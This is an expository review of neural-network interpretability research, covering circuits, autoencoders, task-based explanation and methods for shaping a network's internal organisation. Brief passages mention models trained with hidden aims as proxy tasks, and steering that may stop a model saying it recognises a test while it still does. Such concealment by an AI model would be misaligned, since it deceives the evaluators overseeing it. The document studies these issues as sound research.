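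The choice of parts affected the attribution graphs. The sparsity penalty builds in the assumption that a model represents only a few of its many features at any moment. The type of transcoder also matters. For a prompt that paired Zagreb with Croatia and asked for Copenhagen's partner, a transcoder that treats each layer separately gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues also noticed Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers, an interaction that the cross-layer graph cannot show. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph is less faithful to it.

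There is also more than one description of how language models add. Some researchers started from how the models represent numbers and found evidence of a clock-like algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues regard that work as complementary to their own, and they accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

Ameisen and colleagues also had to use their judgement to group the features. In one prompt, the model completed an acronym for a group with "Digital" in its name. Three features responded to that word in different contexts, and the researchers treated them as one because only the initial D mattered. A researcher has to know what the model is doing before deciding which differences to ignore. The team tried several automatic grouping methods, but none could produce all the groups they needed.

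These assumptions did not determine the findings, however, because assuming what the parts look like does not settle what they do. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, but found that it selected a rhyme in advance. Their claim to make as few assumptions as possible is more defensible than Olah's phrase about having no theory. They admit that they did not formally record their predictions beforehand, so their judgement that they would not have guessed the mechanisms is subjective.

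### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Vilas and colleagues recommend severe tests, which a false explanation would probably fail. They say an explanation of a trained network should at least predict something different from what one would predict for an untrained network.

No one can read through examples for millions of features, so researchers use language models to help label them. Commonly, a language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of it. The description is then scored by how well it predicts where else the feature is active. In 2023, Olah worried that people who use AI to check whether AI is safe also need a reason to trust the AI doing the checking. He preferred that people verify the important parts themselves. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

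In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights and found that the automatic scores did not distinguish these from trained transformers. A likely reason is that even a random network's activations depend on its input words. An autoencoder could find a direction that is active whenever the word "boat" appears, and a language model could label it correctly, even though the network has not learned anything about boats.

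The result means that good labels alone are weak evidence about a network's internal organisation. It does not undermine the findings about rhymes and addition, because those depend on interventions that changed a model's answers in specific ways, and a random network cannot rhyme or add.

By 2026 the doubts extended to the autoencoders themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether they do better than random baselines. The Jacobian lens avoids the labelling problem because each of its directions comes with a token as its label, but it has no separate direction for a concept that lacks its own token.

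### A more pragmatic aim

Neel Nanda, who had reverse-engineered the adding transformer, came to doubt that anyone could understand a large model as thoroughly. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, summarized him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" for technical and practical reasons.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team wanted to work directly on problems that affect whether advanced AI turns out well, and to be able to tell whether its research was making progress. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. For instance, a team could train a model to have a hidden aim and count how often each method uncovers it.

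The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning, training a probe or steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers should develop more complicated methods only if these fail. They can still follow their curiosity for a limited time, but should then check their findings on a proxy task.

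Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported this with an example from Anthropic. Researchers there studied whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, and found simple steering more effective than complex methods.

Some people object that nobody can specify the benefits of basic research in advance. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, also a critical response, grants that such open-ended research is hard to justify when people expect dangerous AI soon, but calls the case for the pragmatic approach "quietly broken".

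The examples of Newton and Darwin are weaker than they look, because they leave out the open-ended research that led nowhere. The rhyming couplets are a better argument, because researchers who expected the model to improvise would have had no reason to design a proxy task about rhymes chosen in advance. Lindsey and colleagues similarly predict that the mechanisms of more capable models will be harder to guess, so exploratory methods will matter more. They also consider simpler top-down methods a useful complement.

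Success on a proxy task can also hide a gap in understanding. If steering stops a model from mentioning that it is in a test, the model may no longer recognise tests, or it may still recognise them without saying so. An explanation of how the model recognises tests has to distinguish these two cases, although someone who only wants to change what the model says can ignore the difference, at least until it matters in a new situation.

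### Joining prediction to intervention

Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, argue that people need explanations that let them predict and change a system's behaviour. A bank that uses a program to score loan applicants should be able to predict that the program will treat women and men equally. A carmaker should know what to change if its vision system fails to detect cyclists.

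They use "top-down" for methods that start from a system's behaviour and fit a simpler model to it. This differs from Cummins's strategy because the simpler model need not be a hypothesis about the system's organisation. One such method, LIME, estimates how small changes to an input would affect the output. It might show that pointy ears make a picture more likely to be classified as a cat. But the system may have no internal state that represents ears, so the method does not identify anything inside it to change. A typical bottom-up method creates pictures that strongly activate one unit. These pictures suggest where to intervene, but they do not predict how the whole system will behave.

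Budding and Zednik recommend what psychologists call cognitive models, which describe the algorithm behind a behaviour and have to fit both the behaviour and the physical parts. They consider causal abstraction and mechanistic interpretability promising examples, even though Olah describes mechanistic interpretability as bottom-up. Their example is the induction head, an attention head that looks for earlier occurrences of the current token and makes whatever followed them more likely. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, the head makes "Potter" more likely the next time "Harry" appears. Researchers found such heads in a tiny model and then in larger ones, where disabling them made the models worse at learning from examples in the text.

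Budding and Zednik see this as a functional analysis that breaks the capacity to predict the next token into simpler capacities, one of which is matched to a part of the network. They are unsure whether either approach will work for very large models, or whether changing the parts these approaches identify would have only the intended effects.

An attribution graph falls short of a cognitive model because it covers only one prompt. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues examined the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A simplified cognitive model based on their findings would estimate the sum and then choose the nearest number with the right last digit. Intervening on the last-digit route should then change the last digit while leaving the answer roughly the right size. The model also predicts which mistakes would occur. If the estimate for 36 + 59 were 101 instead of 92,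 the answer would be 105, the nearest number ending in 5, whereas a pupil who used the school method and forgot to carry the 1 would get 85.

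## Explaining a network by the task it was trained on

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, whereas engineers can describe briefly how they trained the whole model. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers therefore propose explaining a network by what went into its training: the objective, the data, the wiring and the learning rule (the procedure that adjusts the weights, such as gradient descent). *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) pairs each ingredient with a question about the brain:

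| Ingredient | Question about the brain |
|---|---|
| Wiring | What structure is there before learning? |
| Data | What does experience contribute? |
| Objective | Why do the cells in a region respond to the things they do? |
| Learning rule | How does the brain adjust its representations? |

These questions are about why a system came to be the way it is. But someone who asks how a network recognises a cat wants to know the steps between the picture and the answer. The proposal is most useful if answering the first kind of question also helps answer the second.

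### A hundred lines of code

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) starts from the fact that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Students understand the code when they are taught it, yet Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They think a useful description of how it does this would let a programmer write a good object recogniser without training one.

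They doubt that anyone could take in such a description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for Go, and a player who knows a few rules can still improve a great deal by learning more. Object recognition is similarly hard to summarise because so many facts about the world do not follow from other facts. For example, people have to learn both that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Engineers have tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2019 they could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could interpret the smaller networks either.

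The argument has three premises: people can only understand what they can describe compactly, a system that matches human performance on a complicated task has no compact description, and the recipe for training such a system does have one. The third premise is doubtful because the recipe includes the data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact" and asks whether an explanation of vision must include all of ImageNet. Lillicrap and Kording accept that the data cannot be compressed, and would divide an explanation into compact principles and the data. But the principles do not determine what the network learns without the data, and adding the data means the explanation is no longer compact.

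The second premise applies to everything a system has learned, and a single capacity may be much simpler. For instance, a one-line formula closely described the scores of a transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add. They could not have derived that formula from the training recipe alone. Zhong and colleagues used similar recipes and got some networks that used the "clock" algorithm, some that used the "pizza" algorithm, and many that used neither. An engineer with the complete recipe, including the random starting weights, could reproduce a network exactly without understanding how it works.

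The recipe is still the better guide for some purposes. Someone who wants a network that recognises birds will learn more from the code that trained a cat recogniser than from the recogniser's weights. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that researchers may one day find a language for describing trained networks compactly.

### What a hard task rules out

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that the task can explain more than this. They distinguish how a mechanism works from why a system has that mechanism and not another. Biologists often answer the second question by pointing to a function. For example, fins evolved in several separate lineages because they suit an animal that swims. This kind of answer works only if the function leaves few alternatives. If many mechanisms would do equally well, the one we find may be an accident of history.

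Cao and Yamins think that the harder a task is, the fewer networks can do it, and the more likely any two of those networks are to be alike. They call this the contravariance principle. They define task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B.

The counting and comparing networks both give the right output for the four pairs of binary inputs. Suppose we also require an output of 0 for the inputs 0.5 and 0.5. This task is harder, because any network that meets all five requirements also meets the original four. Only the comparing network passes. If the fifth requirement were instead an output of 0.5 for the inputs 0.5 and 0, both networks would pass. A harder task has fewer solutions by definition, and Cao and Yamins themselves call the principle a tautology. But whether the remaining solutions resemble one another depends on the task.

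Their main evidence comes from vision. Researchers trained convolutional networks to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, then used weighted sums of the networks' activations to predict the activity of cells in monkeys' visual areas. The later layers best predicted the later visual areas, and the intermediate layers best predicted the intermediate ones, although training used no brain recordings. Untrained networks, layers paired with the wrong area, and even perfect information about which objects were in the picture all predicted the cells' activity less well.

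Cao and Yamins argue that this success would be a near miracle if the task and the wiring had nothing to do with how the brain sees. The success is good evidence that networks and brains represent some of the same information. But matching a cell's activity with a weighted sum doesn't show that the network and the brain arrived at it by the same steps. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) argues that patterns of alignment across brain regions show the limits of such models.

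Cao and Yamins also use the principle to warn against the usual practice of simplifying a task before studying it, since a simplified task may have many unrelated solutions. They recommend realistic tasks and networks just large enough to perform them. Consistent with this advice, Méloux and colleagues found more rival explanations in larger networks and fewer in networks trained on several logical tasks at once.

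### From a principle to a theorem

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of the principle in *Contravariance Theory*. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if one network's values can be computed as weighted sums of the other's, plus constants. The networks are strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from differences of scale.

For networks that set negative sums to zero, a unit counts as used if its sum is sometimes positive and sometimes negative and the next layer takes account of it. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by *m*, the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design can do the task. If two networks are weakly aligned at that layer and the next, then

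share of matching units ≥ *m*/*d*

where *d* is the number of units in the first network's layer. If the layer has 10 units and the task needs at least 8 of them, at least 80% of the units must match.

In the two taxi networks, no trip gave any unit a negative sum, so the rule for negative sums never had any effect, and neither the tidy arrangement nor the mixed one had an advantage. If a task makes the sums negative on some inputs, the individual units have a role that mixtures of them cannot fill.

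A second theorem applies to networks without redundant units. If two such networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, their earlier layers are strongly aligned too, except for exceptional combinations of weights that a random choice would almost never produce. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that artificial networks and brains probably had to converge, provided that neither has redundant units and that learning doesn't lead to the exceptional weights. They leave both assumptions for future work.

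The theorem also assumes that the networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, which takes more than equal success at the task. The clock and pizza networks answered every sum correctly, but only the pizza network's scores depend on the gap between the two inputs. Two pairs of inputs can therefore have the same clock scores and different pizza scores, so no formula could convert clock scores into pizza scores. Such networks are not weakly aligned at the last layer, so the theorem does not imply that their earlier layers must match.

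Where the theorem does apply, it connects the two kinds of question, because a researcher who has worked out how one network does a task has good reason to expect the same organisation in others. She still has to work out the first network's solution, since the theorem shows that the solutions match but not what they are.

### Predicting errors from next-word training

The task may still allow some predictions about a network before anyone looks inside it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues made such predictions about language models in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They compare this with explaining animals by the problems they face. For example, Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, and they do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which depend less on stored seeds.

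Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected them to do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. They derived this from Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output given the input is in effect looking for the output with the highest value of

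P(input | output) × P(output)

In a simple cipher, only one message fits the coded text, so the first factor should be zero for every other message. But a trained model will not have learned the cipher perfectly. Suppose the correct word is "emit" and the model gives the coded text a probability of 0.8 if the word is "emit" and 0.1 if it is "edit". If "edit" is ten times as common in that context, it scores higher, with 0.1 × 10 = 1 against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for "emit". McCoy and colleagues claim only that models will tend to behave as if they did this calculation, not that they carry it out.

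To test the prediction, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words to make less probable versions, and shuffled those versions to make even less probable ones. They ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, not all of which used these sentences. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on three of the tasks. The counting figures come from Ku and colleagues.

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
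|---|---|---|
| Decode a message whose letters have moved 13 places | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Count the letters in a list | 97% (answer 30) | 17% (answer 29) |

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones. People often hide spoilers online by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, but they seldom shift letters 12 places. GPT-4 correctly decoded a 13-place version of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." It decoded the 12-place version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

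People who can decode one of these ciphers can usually decode the other, so tests designed for people might have missed this weakness. McCoy and colleagues derived specific predictions from the training task, which makes their work a good example of what this kind of explanation can do. But the predictions concern the models' errors, which are incidental effects. Many internal organisations could produce a bias towards probable text, and the experiments do not distinguish between them.

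### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to solve problems by writing out intermediate steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. The model did much better than earlier ones on many of them, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

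At first, the difference in performance between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, partly because the tests were too easy for o1. McCoy and colleagues then gave it lists of words that all began with *i*, so that it had to compare later letters to sort them. It was noticeably better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

Researchers could also count the tokens that o1 used while working towards an answer, though OpenAI hid the text. The model was right 100% of the time when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time when it used the second letters, but it used far more tokens in the second case. Like a response time, a token count can show that one task is harder than another even when the answers are equally good.

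This is a weaker test of the general approach than the original study. If o1 had stopped being sensitive to probability, McCoy and colleagues could have credited its training in reasoning. It was still sensitive, and they attribute this to the next-word training it probably also had. The approach would make firmer predictions if someone could say in advance how much each kind of training should matter.

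The results for o1 also do not show whether the effect persists in its successors. Models that are right almost every time would show little difference in accuracy, so token counts or harder versions of the tasks would be a better test.

### Predicting the shape of internal states

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues used the process that generated a network's data to predict the network's internal states, then tested the prediction. The residual stream is the running set of activations to which each layer of a transformer adds its results.

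Imagine a machine with three hidden states, A, B and C, that prints one letter at a time. In each state, it prints the matching letter with a probability of 0.8 and each of the other two with a probability of 0.1. After printing, it stays in the same state with a probability of 0.9 or moves to each of the others with a probability of 0.05. An observer sees only the letters and tries to predict the next one. The best she can do is to keep track of how probable each state is, using Bayes' rule after every letter and then allowing for a possible move:

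| Letters so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| a | 0.730 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| a, b | 0.369 | 0.522 | 0.109 |

After the first "a", for instance, Bayes' rule gives state A a probability of 0.8. The machine may then change state, so the probability that it is in A for the next letter is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73.

Each row of the table is a belief state. Because the three numbers add up to 1, we can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. Plotting the belief states for every possible sequence of letters produces a pattern that depends only on the machine.

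Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. Its belief states form a fractal, a pattern in which similar shapes recur at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the process's next output, recorded its final residual stream for all inputs, and looked for a two-dimensional projection that matched the belief states. The projection closely resembled the fractal, and the match improved as the transformer's loss fell.

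The researchers had to fit the projection to the calculated belief states, but because the projection was linear, an accidental match was much less likely than with the flexible mappings that Sutter and colleagues studied. The theory also correctly predicted how the network would arrange its internal states, although the network's designers had specified only its outputs. This result is more specific than the fact that an accurate network must contain the necessary information somewhere.

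In Davies and Khakzar's terms, the prediction belongs to semantic interpretation and does not specify the algorithm. An observer updates her belief one letter at a time, whereas a transformer layer processes all the letters in parallel. To address this difference, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) changed the equations for ideal belief updating to account for the limits of attention, and so predicted the patterns inside small transformers in more detail. The data explained what a good predictor should keep track of, but explaining how the transformer did so also required knowing its architecture.

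Researchers can make such predictions only when they know what process generated the data. Shai and colleagues could calculate the belief states because they had chosen the process. Nobody can write down the process that generates internet text, so predicting which belief states a large language model ought to have is much harder.

### Grid cells

The dispute over grid cells shows how difficult it can be to say what the task was. Grid cells are nerve cells near the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each is active when the animal is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a regular triangular pattern. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help an animal track its position from its own movements, which is known as path integration.

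In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino and colleagues trained a network on path integration. The network received a simulated rat's speed and turns and had to predict the activity of simulated place cells, which are each active around one location, and head-direction cells, which signal which way the head is pointing. About a quarter of the units in one hidden layer developed grid-like patterns without being designed to. This suggested that brains have grid cells because path integration requires something like them.

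Schaeffer and colleagues disagreed in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained thousands of networks with different settings and found that nearly all learned path integration but few developed grids. The results depended heavily on how the researchers encoded the position the network had to output. Networks trained to output plain coordinates could track position well without grids. Grids appeared more reliably when each simulated place cell had a ring of reduced activity around its preferred spot, and the width of the area where each cell was active influenced the spacing of the grid.

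Sorscher, Yamins, Nayebi and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* (2022). They argued that Schaeffer and colleagues' results agreed with their existing mathematical theory of which encodings and constraints should produce grids, and that the grids were therefore not fragile. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues answered that this agreement supported their own point, since the conditions in the theory had little to do with path integration. They also found the theory less accurate than its defenders claimed.

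Both sides can accept that path integration alone does not guarantee grid cells. If the encoding counts as part of the task, the task may explain the grid cells, but someone has to show that the brain uses a similar encoding. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the networks cannot provide that evidence, because their designers chose the encoding. But a result that depends on particular conditions can still have a good explanation, as Sorscher and colleagues argue.

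Cao and Yamins could use the contravariance principle to say that tracking a position in a small room is an easy task, so it should have many solutions. This explanation needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on whether networks solved the task in different ways, because otherwise the principle can explain any result. Yamins and Nayebi's *m* is such a measure in theory, but finding it requires knowing the fewest units with which any network of a given design could do the task.

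### The right problem and an approximate mechanism

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to the old dispute over whether the mind contains a symbolic system. Such a system, like logic, grammar or a programming language, combines symbols according to rules. Psychologists have argued that the mind must contain one because people can recombine familiar parts. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". People also produce sentences that nobody has produced before and learn from few examples.

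Griffiths and colleagues point out that neural networks can now do much of this. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure not found in its training data. These abilities therefore no longer show that a mind or a network follows rules internally.

The networks acquired these abilities by training on language, code and mathematics, all of which have symbolic structure. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that a symbolic system can still be the right account at Marr's computational level, even if the mechanism only approximates it.

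A study of GPT-4's arithmetic by McCoy and colleagues illustrates the difference. They asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, and it correctly answered 622.4. When they asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The rules of arithmetic explain what the right answers are and why the first answer was correct, but they apply equally to both problems, so they don't explain why GPT-4 got only the first one right. It probably did so because the first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common on the internet. The error is evidence about GPT-4's mechanism that the rules alone could not have provided.

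On this view, both sides of the past-tense dispute could be partly right. The rule that adds "-ed" could describe what a child is learning, as Pinker and Prince thought, even if nothing in the child's head contains the rule, as Rumelhart and McClelland thought. But the success of networks does not show that people lack internal rules. Language models train on trillions of words, whereas a child hears perhaps 10 million to 100 million, so the two may learn in different ways. The networks might also contain symbolic systems. Griffiths and colleagues expect networks to fall somewhere between implementing such a system and having nothing like it. They want researchers to look inside networks to find out, and to work out what would count as implementing a symbolic system.

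Which symbolic system is the right description of a model depends on how the model was trained as well as on what it does. A model that makes mistakes in arithmetic could be approximating addition or computing some other function perfectly, and its answers fit both descriptions. We call the wrong answers errors because the model learned from text in which most sums are correct.

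## Can a designer fix the internal organisation of a trained network?

An engineer who wanted a transformer to add by the clock algorithm, and not by the pizza, would have needed some way to choose it. The argument that she could not have chosen it has four premises:

1. Top-down design requires an analysis of the capacity into simpler steps.
2. Engineers train networks because they lack such an analysis.
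3. Training selects weights by the outputs they give on examples.
4. Many internal organisations give the same outputs.

If all of this is true, specifying a capacity and training a network to have it does not determine how the network will exercise it. According to Cummins, the top-down strategy requires first having an analysis of the capacity. Dennett pointed out that giving every part a job also requires the designer to foresee in detail what the system will have to do, whereas learning, like natural selection, uses whatever parts are available in whatever way helps.

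The argument applies only to designers who specify the capacity and leave the rest to training. A designer may instead use an algorithm she knows for the task or change what training rewards, and researchers have tried both.

### Writing an algorithm into the weights

An engineer who knows an algorithm can sometimes calculate the weights instead of training them. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language for this purpose. Its instructions correspond to the two main things a transformer does. Some change the value at each position in a text separately, as the hidden units do. Others select some positions and average their values, as attention does.

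Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that translates RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. Their main example reports, at each letter of a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

1. Write 1 at every "x" and 0 at every other letter.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the 1s and 0s over the selected positions.

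| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average so far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Tracr turns the first step into hidden units that work as a lookup table, and the other two into an attention head that gives equal weight to every letter so far. Each variable gets its own activations, so there is no superposition. The resulting transformer has 14 activations at each position. Twelve describe the input, one holds the 1 or 0, and one holds the average.

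Lindner and colleagues also compiled programs for sorting numbers and for checking whether brackets balance. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) does something similar with a language based on production systems, the sets of if-then rules that some psychologists use to model thinking.

So a designer can choose a transformer's algorithm if she can write it down. But people usually train networks for capacities that nobody can write a program for, such as recognising a cat or holding a conversation. Lindner and colleagues think nobody is ever likely to compile a full language model. They built Tracr mainly to test interpretability methods on networks they already understood, much as Jonas and Kording tested neuroscientists' methods on a chip.

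Weiss and colleagues found that their RASP programs also helped to predict how many layers and attention heads a transformer needed for a task. But according to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the trained transformers' attention resembled that of the programs to varying degrees, and only partially matched it for reversing a string. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes short RASP programs as defining functions that are easy for transformers to represent, but a transformer may represent the same function differently from the program.

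A network can lose an algorithm that a designer has written into it. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress their sorting transformer into fewer activations. They kept its weights fixed and trained only the translation between the original activations and the smaller set. Their loss penalised wrong outputs and departures from the original activations in each layer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original had a separate activation for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed network seemed to represent the position by the size of a single activation.

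### Training a network to match an algorithm

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more direct way to constrain internal states during training. The method, interchange intervention training, uses the same swaps that test for causal abstraction. The designer writes an algorithm and assigns each of its variables to particular units in the network. Each training step makes one swap and adjusts the weights to move the network's answer closer to the algorithm's.

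Their smallest example is a network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are true:

unit 1 = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input

unit 2 = 0.05 × first input + 0.50 × second input

The network answers "true" if the two units add up to more than 1, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. The designer wants unit 1 to represent the first input and unit 2 the second. Suppose the base input is 0 and 1, and the source input is 1 and 0. If we copy the value of unit 1 from the source run into the base run, the total is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 and the network answers "false". The algorithm now has "true" in both variables, so it answers "true". The network and the algorithm disagree in this way on six of the 32 possible swaps.

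One training step on this swap raises 0.45 to about 0.50 and 0.50 to about 0.55, and slightly changes the weights on the two units and the threshold. The total after the swap is now 1.08, above the threshold of 0.95, so the network answers "true". All 32 swaps succeed, and the four ordinary answers stay the same. A loss that counted only wrong answers would not have changed the original network, because its four ordinary answers were already correct.

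In a harder test, the network was given four handwritten digits arranged in a square and had to name one of them. The top-left digit determined which one: 0 to 3 meant the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training examples left out certain digits in certain positions, such as a 1 in the top right. The designers' algorithm identifies all four digits, then uses the top-left one to choose which of the others to name. The table shows how networks did on the combinations left out of training.

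| Training | Correct answers | Swaps that matched the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, with extra examples made by exchanging digits between pictures | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |

The method did not reduce accuracy on the original training examples, but it depended on swaps between different places, such as copying the state for the top-right digit into the units for the bottom-left one. Without these swaps, the network got only 0.1% of the new combinations right.

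The designer also has to find units that can play the assigned role. Geiger and colleagues had to assign each digit to units directly above its part of the picture, and assigning the digits to layers nearer the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for people with type 1 diabetes, likewise notes that different assignments can give different results. On a third task, following commands in a simulated grid, the method helped much less. Even combined with another training technique, it produced the right actions in only 15% of cases that required a new direction of travel, compared with none for ordinary training.

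The algorithm for the four digits does not specify how to recognise a handwritten digit. Geiger and colleagues analysed the part of the task they understood and left the rest to training. A designer can therefore work from the top down with an incomplete analysis if training can supply the missing steps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a flexible mapping supplied an algorithm that the network lacked, but this cannot happen when the designer chooses the units in advance. Even then, a good match between the network and the algorithm does not rule out other algorithms, as Méloux and colleagues showed.

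### Choosing where a network learns

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for a designer to influence a network's internal organisation without specifying the algorithm it will use. The designer chooses which parts of the network learn from which examples. Ordinary gradient descent can change any weight that affects the loss, but gradient routing multiplies the gradients at chosen points in the network by numbers the designer sets for each example, usually 1 to let the gradient through or 0 to block it. The network still uses all its parts to calculate its answers.

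Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the picture. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the second, and added a penalty on the total activity. They then trained a new decoder that received only the second half. It could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. The failure on 0 to 4 was not inevitable, because a network trained on only five of the digits can usually compress and reconstruct the other five quite well.

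They then trained a language model with 303 million weights and routed what it learned about predicting the word "California" to a single activation in layers 6 to 18. By increasing that activation, they could make the model write about California. The activation was also closely associated with words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this spread to related material "absorption". They think that once a useful feature has formed in one place, the network also uses it for related examples and has less need to learn it elsewhere.

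A designer could use gradient routing to remove dangerous knowledge. In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the training updates from 20 words connected with virology to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. They deleted those units and briefly retrained the model on general text. To see whether the knowledge would return, they retrained the model on two virology texts. Its loss on other virology texts was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on general text.

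The method reduces performance. When Cloud and colleagues tried to remove a smaller model's ability to write stories about forests and trees, the model also became worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed. But when they had labelled only some of the forest stories, routing removed more of the ability than training a new model without the labelled stories did. The results also depended heavily on which data they routed and where in the network they routed it.

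Gradient routing lets a designer choose where a network learns something, but not how the network does it. The designer of the virology model knows which units to delete, but she does not know how they represent a virus or what calculations they perform. Control over location may be enough to make a model safer, and gradient routing requires much less knowledge than interchange intervention training.

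### Leaving a network with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make training produce a readable organisation without choosing that organisation themselves. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest networks, only about one in a thousand was nonzero. A unit with so few connections is less able to mix several concepts or to share one concept with many other units.

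They tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when every other unit was frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.

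A second circuit determines whether the network closes a Python list with one bracket or two, since a list inside another list needs two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This is the same operation as in the compiled program for counting "x", although nobody wrote it into this network. A later attention head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list.

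A simplified example shows where this method should fail. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list has an average of 0.1 and a nested list 0.2, so the network can tell them apart. After twenty tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, so the network will close it with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that their network made this mistake on long lists. They could also make it use two brackets for a simple list by putting extra opening brackets in a comment. Ordinary transformers of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

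Sparse networks are easier to read, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of similar ability. The team also had difficulty keeping the circuits readable in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a special network is a downside, but he accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

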